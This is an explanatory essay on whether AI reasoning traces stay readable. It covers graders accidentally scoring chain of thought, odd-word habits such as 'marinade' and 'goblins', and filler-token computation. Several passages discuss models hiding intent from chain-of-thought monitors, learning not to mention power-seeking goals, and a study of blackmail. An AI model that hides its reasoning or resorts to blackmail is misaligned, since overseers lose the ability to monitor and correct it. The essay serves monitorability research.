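Anthropic's Claude models are an uncertain test of whether reasoning stays readable without a reward for readability. Their reasoning is readable, and nostalgebraist pointed to Anthropic's statement that it had stopped directly scoring the reasoning from Claude 4.5 onwards. In a December 2025 addition to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic (2025) affirmed its practice of not training on the chain of thought. But these models first learned to imitate the reasoning of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic had scored that earlier reasoning. nostalgebraist calls this a good starting point, and Schoen calls it inherited pressure. Both descriptions are accurate.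 The two writers disagree about how long a readable style lasts once the pressure stops, and we can't use Claude to settle that if the pressure never fully stopped.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Many training tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers use a language model, called a grader, to read the transcript and score it. A developer who wants to leave the reasoning unscored has to remove it before the grader reads the transcript, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have failed to do so.

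Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases in which Anthropic exposed a model's chain of thought (CoT) to the reward during training. In the largest case, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

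Redwood thinks a person checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the largest error. That error affected 8% of samples, so the chance that none of the 100 would contain it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss an error affecting 0.01% of samples 99% of the time. A company can therefore sincerely but wrongly say that it does not train on reasoning.

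Redwood concluded that the errors significantly reduce confidence that Claude's reasoning would reveal any intent to misbehave. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on reading that reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude puts much less of its thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that training is largely responsible, but he doesn't think the errors were the main cause. Claude does not separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training that rewards polished answers can also polish the reasoning (spillover). The examples that Claude imitates before reinforcement learning may also leave out some of the thinking.

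The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free from this kind of pressure. OpenAI later built a system to detect such errors and scanned its past training runs. It found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage, and let Redwood examine a draft of its findings.

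According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI's two main arguments were that seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that monitorability, as judged by a second model, stayed about the same through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference in monitorability, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

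Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised. The remaining concern is that a very small effect could still matter in a very large training run. OpenAI had compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and they agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different instructions. If two such graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of scores. Redwood supposes that the whole run might have had ten trillion tokens. The amount of text on which the reasoning changed the score could then be as high as:

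10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately scored the reasoning. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this evidence convincing for those properties but not for rarer ones. It estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had taught the models to stop mentioning concerning things, such as a goal of gaining power.

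### Why these cases blur comparisons

The accidents show why the hypothesis can't be tested by comparing the readability of released models whose developers scored the reasoning with that of models whose developers didn't. Exposure ranges from under 0.01% to 8% of samples, and developers sometimes discover it only after release. Spillover can also affect reasoning that no grader sees. And because models learn from the text of earlier models, they can inherit the effects of an error made a generation before.

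Even a model whose reasoning is known to have been scored in training is hard to classify, because the scoring may not have rewarded readability. The graders in these accidents had no instructions to favour clear English. They might have rewarded neat or confident reasoning, penalised reasoning that admitted a shortcut, or ignored the reasoning altogether. nostalgebraist makes a similar point about o3, whose safety training seems to have made its reasoning less readable. Schoen replies that this training had the model imitate examples, and that rewarding pleasant reasoning through reinforcement learning is a different kind of pressure with different effects. If so, one would need to know whether a developer trained on the reasoning, how it did so, and what the scoring favoured.

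OpenAI tested whether another model could still extract the relevant facts from the reasoning, and Redwood was worried about what the reasoning might leave out. Neither investigation was about readability itself. A model could pass both tests while using more and more private vocabulary, or it could write clear English that omits its real reasons.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser, harder to interpret and more full of jargon than that of earlier models. This weakens the idea that Claude's reasoning is permanently readable, but both sides can explain it, either as drift that the remaining pressure to stay readable failed to stop or as a modest change in style. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report again discussed the exposure of reasoning to grading, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarized as happening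 "quite a lot".

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in how their system card summarises training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers thought the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. A model's answers could be clearer whatever its reasoning looks like, so this doesn't show that Anthropic trained the reasoning to be legible.

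### An experiment that could separate the two views

Researchers could answer much of this question by training copies of one base model that differ only in their starting point and reward. Some copies would go straight into reinforcement learning. Others would first be trained to imitate clear reasoning written by people, because reasoning from earlier models could carry over the effects of those models' training. Researchers would reward half of each group only for correct answers, and the other half for readable reasoning as well.

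Several precautions would avoid the problems that spoil comparisons between released models. The tasks should have short answers that a program can check, such as a number, so that the answers contain no polished writing that could influence the reasoning. There should be no length penalty. The readability reward should depend on whether a frozen reader can correctly explain what the reasoning means, since Lee and colleagues showed that a reward for fluency still allows codes. The reader has to be frozen because one that trained alongside the model could learn its private vocabulary. Lewis and colleagues froze one of their negotiators for the same reason.

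At regular checkpoints, the researchers would test how much of the reasoning people can follow without knowing which copy wrote it. They would also compare word frequencies with the starting model's and check whether each copy keeps using the same names for the same things. The runs would need thousands of steps, as R1-Zero's did, because a short run might end before any drift became visible. They would also need several repeats with different random seeds.

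The most informative copies are those that start with clear reasoning and are rewarded only for correct answers. If Schoen is right, word meanings will shift in most of them, and the readability reward will largely prevent this. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn should expect many of them to stay readable, with large differences between starting points and perhaps between seeds. The closest existing result is DeepSeek's test of its language consistency reward, but that tracked only which language the model used. If meanings changed as gradually as language consistency declined in that test, starting with clear reasoning would only delay the drift, and developers would need to know how many training steps the reasoning stays clear.

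## How can a word habit reinforce itself?

Even if training doesn't score wording, GRPO can accidentally make a model use an odd word more often, because it credits incidental words as much as decisive steps. *SAEPO* (2026) is meant to fix this weakness. The model's developer can then spread the habit by training later models on text that contains the word. There is good evidence for this spread, but only indirect evidence that o3's odd words began by accident.

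### A useless word in eight rollouts

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right four times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The word "marinade" appears once in three of the correct rollouts and once in one of the wrong ones, and it has no effect on any of the answers. If the rollouts are equally long, the pushes add up as follows:

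| | Correct rollouts (+1 each) | Wrong rollouts (−1 each) | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "marinade" | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Without "marinade" | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Training makes "marinade" more likely for each of the three correct solutions that used it, and less likely for the one incorrect solution that did. On balance, it also makes whatever the model wrote instead in the other four rollouts less likely. As a result, the model is slightly more likely to write "marinade" the next time it reaches a similar point in a problem. Training doesn't check whether the three correct solutions needed the word.

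1a3orn compares a self-reinforcing word habit to that of an athlete who wins some big games in red socks and then wears red socks to every big game. 1a3orn calls such habits spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products of something useful that have no use of their own.

### When only chance is at work

If "marinade" has no link to success, the opposite split is just as likely. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rollouts contain the word:

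| Correct and wrong rollouts with the word | Ways | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1 | +4 |
| 3 and 1 | 16 | +2 |
| 2 and 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 16 | −2 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | −4 |

The average push is zero, but the pushes in any one training run rarely cancel exactly. Like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, their total after n uses of the word is typically about √n above or below zero. That is about 10 after 100 uses and 100 after 10,000. The word's rate therefore rises or falls by chance. 1a3orn calls this natural drift and compares it to the language of people cut off on an island for four centuries, which would change without becoming any better suited to the island.

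A word's frequency drifts more slowly when almost none or almost all of the rollouts contain it. If none of the eight rollouts contains the word, training has no use of it to reinforce or discourage. If all eight contain it once, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. A word that never helped can therefore drift into nearly every rollout and stay there.

A model can change a lot by chance when it is trained with random rewards, which have no link to any word or answer. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, 16 times on the same stored responses, with different random rewards in each run. The checkpoint's accuracy on arithmetic problems was 13.5% before training. After 500 updates, accuracy had risen by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but in one run it had reached 80%.

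The effects of chance seem to have depended on abilities the model already had. When Mao and colleagues gave prompts of random tokens to a slightly later checkpoint, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. When they put an instruction to solve a maths problem around the random tokens, one run reached 68.5%. They measured accuracy, not vocabulary, so the experiment shows only that uninformative rewards can move single runs far from the average.

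GRPO's clipping rule may also keep the pushes from cancelling. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that if the rule limits each update to a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token with a probability of 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. This would favour words that the model already uses often, so it could entrench a habit but would hardly help a rare word become one. Researchers disagree about whether this suspected bias is large enough to matter. The dispute began when random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and finds it unresolved.

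In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran GRPO 60 times on the same 2-billion-parameter model, with the same prompts in the same order. By the end of training, the model wrote hyphenated word salad in one run, sounded like a party loyalist in another, and claimed human-like feelings in others. But the model was scoring its own answers, so a chance change early in training could affect how it scored later answers as well as what it wrote. A program that checks answers against a known solution doesn't change during training, so reasoning models trained with one should differ less from run to run.

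### When the word accompanies good reasoning

A useless word can also be linked to success without causing it. Suppose that half of a model's rollouts are careful and half are careless, and that the model happens to write "marinade" more often in the careful ones:

| | Careful rollouts | Careless rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "marinade" | 30% | 10% |
| Reach the right answer, with or without the word | 60% | 40% |

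"Marinade" appears in 20% of rollouts, and 55% of those are correct, compared with 50% of all rollouts. Each use of the word therefore receives an average push of 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10. Over a long training run, even a link this weak outweighs chance. After 100 uses, the total push is about +10, no larger than chance would typically produce. After 10,000 uses, it is about +1,000, ten times the typical effect of chance.

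This total exaggerates how much the word gains, because GRPO also raises the probability of everything else the model writes at the same points. After careful reasoning, a rollout succeeds 60% of the time whether or not "marinade" comes next, so on average the word gains nothing over its alternatives there. It becomes more common mainly because careful reasoning becomes more common. If every rollout became careful, the share with "marinade" would rise from 20% to 30% and then stop.

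"Marinade" can become even more common if the network uses overlapping parameters for the word and for careful reasoning, because an update that strengthens the reasoning then also strengthens the word. Training is also more likely to reinforce odd words by accident on hard problems. When only one rollout in a group succeeds, it gets a very large advantage, and no other successful rollout makes the alternatives to its odd words more likely. 1a3orn imagines a model that reasons well, stumbles, repeats a word several times and still gets the right answer. Training then makes both the reasoning and the repetition more likely.

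The order also matters, because if "marinade" came before the careful reasoning and made it more likely, the word would be useful and therefore not a spandrel.

Repeated training runs could show whether a word habit began by luck or through an accidental link to success. Copies trained from the same checkpoint with different random seeds should pick up different odd words if luck is responsible, and mostly the same ones if the words were linked to good reasoning from the start. Outsiders have only one o3 to examine, so they can't make this comparison.

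### Gibberish in Meta's Code World Model

Training can reinforce odd text by accident, as Meta saw with its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. *CWM* (2025) reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase again later, because some rollouts that contain gibberish succeed, and training reinforces the gibberish along with the rest of the rollout. Meta used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

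The problem was worst in software engineering tasks, where the model could take up to 128 turns and fill a context of 131,000 tokens before it received a reward. When one reward covers more text, more irrelevant text can be reinforced along with the text that led to success. It is less clear why gibberish would increase again after declining. One possibility is that a more capable model can write a garbled passage, recover and still pass the tests, so the garbling no longer lowers its reward.

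Meta stopped the increase by discarding any rollout that contained a token from roughly the rarest fifth of the model's vocabulary to which the model had given a probability below about 1 in 950,000. That is less than the token's probability in a uniformly random draw from the vocabulary. This rule worked better than detectors that relied only on probability and position.

*CWM* gives no figures for how common the gibberish was, and the text that Meta filtered out was probably different from o3's. A habitual "marinade" would pass the filter, because the model gives a word a high probability once it is a habit. But Meta's explanation is the best direct support for accidental credit in a large training run, because Meta's developers watched the change happen and stopped it by withholding the reinforcement.

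### How a slight preference can produce "delve"

Accidental credit can reinforce a word that nobody likes, but chatbots probably overuse "delve" and "intricate" because people reward the wording itself. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward tested whether the overuse comes from training on human preferences, where people compare pairs of responses and developers train the model towards the kind they choose. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had listed preference training as one of several possible causes, along with the choice of algorithm and settings such as temperature.

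Researchers gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The Base version had only learned to predict text, while the Instruct version had also been trained on human preferences. Instruct used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for Base. The largest increase, 84-fold, was for "nuanced", but Base used that word only once or twice in the whole experiment, so the ratio is unreliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in Instruct's text than in the original, human-written second halves.

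Instruct had received other training too, so Juzek and Ward checked whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant saw pairs of abstracts with the same subject and length and chose one from each pair. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words that Instruct favoured. Juzek and Ward removed nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

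Such a small preference can still have a large effect. The usual model of preference training takes the gap between two texts' rewards to be the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other:

reward gap = log(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

If training then reached the optimum under a KL penalty, it would multiply the relative odds of the preferred text by exp(0.096 / β), which is 2.6 when β is 0.1 and about 120 when β is 0.02. Raters could therefore create a conspicuous habit without noticing that they had a preference.

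The experiment supports the general explanation, but it is weaker evidence about any particular word. Juzek and Ward excluded every abstract that contained one of the 21 most notorious words, so they did not test "delve". Participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", possibly because they had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing.

This explanation would apply to o3 only if a person or program had read and scored its reasoning. "Vantage illusions parted" also lacks the obvious appeal that "delve", which sounds scholarly, has to a hurried rater.

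### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one word habit from a reward to its spread across several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked OpenAI's investigators to include those words in the search. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this alarming at the time, and it thinks the habit may have started even earlier.

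With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" came with an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore had, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

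(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instruction explains part of this, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors. But mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

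This comparison can't show whether the score rose because of the creatures themselves or the playful writing around them. If it was the playful writing, the goblins became more common partly because they appeared in it, much as "marinade" did in the example of careful reasoning. Either way, the score depended on how the answer was written, unlike a reward for getting a number right.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet mentions of goblins also increased without that instruction. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instruction started much lower.

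OpenAI then describes a loop that could reinforce the habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the playful outputs mention goblins, so goblins become more common in rollouts. Developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

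OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

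The goblins appeared in final answers, and training directly rewarded the text that contained them, so they are good evidence of how a habit spreads. They don't show how o3's unusual words began. Wu and colleagues make the related point that researchers can infer little about a model's final answers from a phrase that keeps recurring in its visible reasoning, and should count phrases in each separately.

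### How far a habit spreads

OpenAI's account raises the question of why a habit learned under one instruction appears under others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by training small models to mention goblins. They generated answers that always included a goblin, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on those answers under each of 15 system prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. They then tested every copy under other prompts.

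After training with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Training with a prompt based on OpenAI's Nerdy personality had a much narrower effect, with a rate 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default would change that shared character, while training under an unusual prompt would mostly change how the model behaves under that prompt.

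If so, a Nerdy reward alone should not have spread goblins as widely as OpenAI observed. Earlier training may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained some copies on goblins in two stages, first without a system prompt and then with one of three specialised prompts:

| Training on goblins | Goblins under the specialised prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
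| With the specialised prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the specialised one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit appeared almost only under the specialised prompt unless the model had already learned it by default. In that case, further training with the specialised prompt also raised its rate under other prompts, from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that the creature mentions predated GPT-5.1, and its finding that mentions of goblins had entered the general fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's models first learned it from a reward, so the result isn't a replication.

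They also found a way to keep the habit mostly within the training prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B with the generic prompt again, but added a KL penalty for changing its behaviour when there was no system prompt. The model then mentioned goblins in 61.0% of its answers under the training prompt and only 4.5% under other prompts.

This suggests that a habit a reasoning model learns under ordinary instructions will also appear in tasks other than those where it arose. o3 used the same odd words in chemistry questions and tests of honesty, as one would expect if it had learned them as part of its default way of reasoning.

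### From one model to the next

When DeepSeek went back to the original base model for R1, it discarded the drift in the parameters. But a new model can still pick up the drift if developers fine-tune it on an old model's rollouts.

*CWM* describes this practice in detail. Meta trained an early version of its model by reinforcement learning on software tasks, had it write many solutions, and fine-tuned the checkpoint it had started from on the good ones. It did this over three main rounds, each time from the same checkpoint. The fine-tuned model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. The gain shows why developers reuse rollouts despite the risk of copying bad habits.

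Whether a habit survives depends on how the developer selects the text. Meta kept solutions that passed all the hidden tests without tool-use errors, which helped remove a tendency to make editing mistakes. Filtering for correct answers doesn't remove a harmless word. In the example of careful and careless rollouts, "marinade" appears in 20% of all rollouts and 22% of the correct ones. A new model that imitates the correct ones starts reinforcement learning with the word in about a fifth of its attempts, even if its base model would almost never have written it.

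Habits can also pass from one company's model to another's. Meta fine-tuned the Code World Model on two public collections of math and programming solutions built with DeepSeek-R1, so any peculiarities in R1's reasoning could have reached Meta's model.

The same process could explain why GPT-5 shares "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" with o3. Chance alone can't plausibly explain the overlap. If two models each picked up five odd words independently and at random from a list of 10,000, they would share an average of 5 × 5 / 10,000, or 0.0025, words, whereas these two share at least three.

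OpenAI has not said how GPT-5 acquired the words. It could have fine-tuned GPT-5 on o3's chains of thought or continued training from o3. It could also have trained GPT-5 separately on similar data and tasks, which might have reinforced the same words in both models because they happened to be associated with success. This last explanation is weaker, because models from DeepSeek and Qwen have also trained heavily on mathematics and programming and don't seem to have these habits. If it is correct, something particular to OpenAI's data or rewards would have to be responsible.

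GPT-5's early checkpoints would show which explanation is right. If GPT-5 was already writing "marinade" when its reinforcement learning began, it inherited the word. If the word was rare then and became common later, OpenAI's training produced the same habit a second time, which would make luck an unlikely explanation for o3 as well.

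## Do the strange words help the model think?

The strange words probably help little, if at all, but outsiders can't test this by deleting "marinade" from o3's hidden reasoning and checking whether the answers get worse. Experiments on other models show that tokens with no meaning to a human reader can improve a model's answers. But the clearest gains came when models had to answer without reasoning in words, or when researchers had trained them specifically to use such tokens.

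### Six explanations and their predictions

1a3orn lists six possible causes of odd language and suggests evidence that would distinguish them. A dash means that 1a3orn makes no prediction.

| Explanation | If the odd words are removed or penalised | Where they should appear | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better language: the words make thinking more efficient | Accuracy falls a lot | — | Similar to a human language |
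| Spandrels: the words are useless by-products of good reasoning | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all | — | No particular pattern |
| Clearing the context: filler pushes a stale line of thought into the past | Accuracy falls somewhat, or fewer problems are solved over several attempts | In large blocks, and less in models with tools | No particular pattern |
| Deliberate hiding: the model disguises its thoughts | — | Mostly where people might check the reasoning | — |
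| Random drift: the language changes without getting better | A penalty costs no accuracy | — | — |
| Conflicting habits: two learned routines interfere with each other | — | On unusual questions, without much growth during training | — |

These causes can combine. 1a3orn suggests that a word might begin as a spandrel (a by-product with no function), spread because it helps to clear the context, and later become useful in reasoning.

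Removing the strange words isn't enough to show whether they are random drift or a better language. If "watchers" has simply replaced "graders", deleting it removes information, just as deleting "graders" would. A better test is to replace "watchers" with "graders", which shouldn't hurt the model's performance if the new word is no better than the old one.

### Topics and word frequencies

Conflicting habits are less likely to be the main cause because o3's odd vocabulary grew during training, and because o3 often used "marinade" on ordinary science questions, which it had probably practised. The context-clearing explanation fits the passage in which o3 repeats itself, writes "Let's step back" and returns to the question. But if Schoen is right that the long repetitions came mostly from safety training, then o3 learned them for some reason other than their help in solving problems.

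The prediction about tools also fits the evidence poorly. Meta's Code World Model produced the most gibberish in software tasks, where it had tools to break up its reasoning. Those tasks were also very long, so this isn't a fair comparison. A comment under *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* suggests that "overshadow" would look more like filler if it were scattered through grade-school arithmetic. On an easy problem, a model has little to gain from inventing an efficient language or escaping a stale line of thought.

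Word frequencies are less useful than they first seem. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in human languages is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. 1a3orn expects a working language to follow a refined version of the law.

Random typing produces a similar curve, as Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, shows. Suppose that a program presses the space bar 18% of the time and otherwise picks one of 26 letters at random. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes any particular word 26/0.82, or about 32, times rarer. Frequency therefore falls roughly as

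1 / r^(ln 32 / ln 26) ≈ 1 / r^1.06

A curve like this can't show that words have meaning. It would be even less informative for o3, because a few odd words in a mostly English text would barely change the curve.

How freely the words combine may be better evidence of whether they help the model think. One reader found that "marinade" occurred 114 times in the transcripts of a sandbagging test, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A word that almost always appears in the same phrase adds little information to it. However, a few long loops could account for many of these uses, so the count is weak evidence about isolated uses.

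### Can a meaningless vocabulary become a language?

In *Thinking Without Words*, IBM researchers Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) built a reasoning vocabulary from 64 new tokens that had no meaning at the start. Models wrote a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before answering. The researchers first trained each model with an ordinary chain of thought that the new tokens could draw on but the answer could not, so any information from that reasoning had to reach the answer through the tokens. They then removed the chain of thought and continued training with reinforcement learning.

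The results for Qwen3-8B on the MATH500 problems were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| New tokens, both stages | 90.8% | 144 |
| Ordinary reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

A model can therefore reason well in a language that people can't read. In a separate test, shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order also mattered. The tokens' frequencies came to follow a power law during training, as 1a3orn would expect of a language.

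Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy slightly below the original model's. The new tokens became a good substitute for written reasoning only after the model had learned to compress it into them. This makes it less likely that o3 turned "marinade" into an efficient code merely by being rewarded for right answers. The comparison isn't exact, because "marinade" already had a meaning that o3 could have extended, while the new tokens began with random internal representations.

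### Why deleting the words can mislead

An obvious way to test whether an odd word helps is to delete it from a chain of thought, let the model continue and see whether it still gets the answer right. However, accuracy could fall just because the edited text is unfamiliar to the model. If a model has learned to write "marinade" at a certain point, deleting the word leaves a passage that the model would rarely have written itself.

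In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn and penalised it for putting anything relevant to the second question in its reasoning about the first. The model learned to write filler in the first reasoning block and got 96.5% of the second questions right. When the researchers deleted the filler, accuracy fell to 94.4%. Replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy, so the model needed something in that position but not the specific text it had written.

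Unfamiliar edits can also make a passage look less important than it is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where they could resort to blackmail. Inserting sentences the researchers had written to express doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning. Models often ignored or corrected text that didn't fit their own line of thought.

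Arun Jose, whose scores for illegible reasoning featured in the dispute over readability, also made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and their accuracy fell by 53%. But when Jose sampled repeated attempts at the same questions, the less legible attempts were no more successful. The illegible passages may therefore have contained necessary working without the strange wording itself helping. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because the models had difficulty continuing from text with large gaps.

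A better experiment would stop the model just before it writes "marinade" and have it continue from there many times. Chance would determine which continuations began with the word, and the model would have written all of them itself. Any difference in accuracy between continuations that begin with the word and those that don't would measure its effect at that point.

However, "marinade" might return later in a continuation and reduce the difference. Macar and colleagues found that ideas often reappear after removal, so they counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed away. But if o3 tends to write "marinade" when it is stuck, keeping only the continuations in which the word never returns would select the attempts that went smoothly. Researchers should therefore also report the results for all continuations.

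Such an experiment would need many samples. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used 50 continuations from each step of a model's reasoning to estimate how much the step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. That is enough to find large jumps, but an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An experiment would need about 39,000 continuations with the word and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point.

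*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sometimes put a random Tibetan character or an unused token into otherwise coherent reasoning and then mostly ignored it. At those points, the three most probable tokens had a median combined probability of 0.7, and the most probable one was usually a sensible word such as "the". The remaining probability was spread over a huge number of unlikely tokens, and the model occasionally sampled one.

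A rule that excluded extremely improbable tokens reduced the share of responses flagged for gibberish from 19.9% to 0.1%. The model continued with a more probable token instead. The excluded tokens look like sampling accidents rather than a private language. Like Meta's filter, the rule wouldn't remove an established habit such as o3's use of "marinade".

### Extra steps of computation

Jose proposes that an odd word can help even if it adds nothing to the argument. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and later tokens can use the results, so every extra token lets the model do more computation, whatever the token means. Jose expects accuracy to fall slightly without the odd words. Schoen has the same intuition after reading many of o3's transcripts.

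Researchers test this idea with filler, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. In 2023, replacing a chain of thought with dots gave commercial models no benefit. A year later, small models could learn to use dots, but only with special training. More recent large models benefit without it. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 of them by having them count to 100 before answering, with no other reasoning allowed:

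| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-step arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multi-step arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The best evidence that models compute during filler comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, where the model has to recall 35 and then add. The researchers could often read intermediate numbers like the 35 from the model's internal states at the filler dots.

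They also copied the model's internal states at the dots from one question into a second question that had the same number to add but a different fact. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. This shows that the states at the dots held information specific to the question and that the model used it.

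Filler can also help when the model can't use it to work on the problem. In one of the multiplication experiments with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from drawing on the question, and the gain remained. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention over the rest of the prompt.

These results make Jose's view plausible, especially for the rows of dots in GPT-5's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about o3's words, because the models in these experiments had no other tokens to work with, whereas o3 could write thousands of ordinary tokens, each of which also gave it a step of computation. An occasional "marinade" adds almost no computation to that, and "let me think" would add at least as much.

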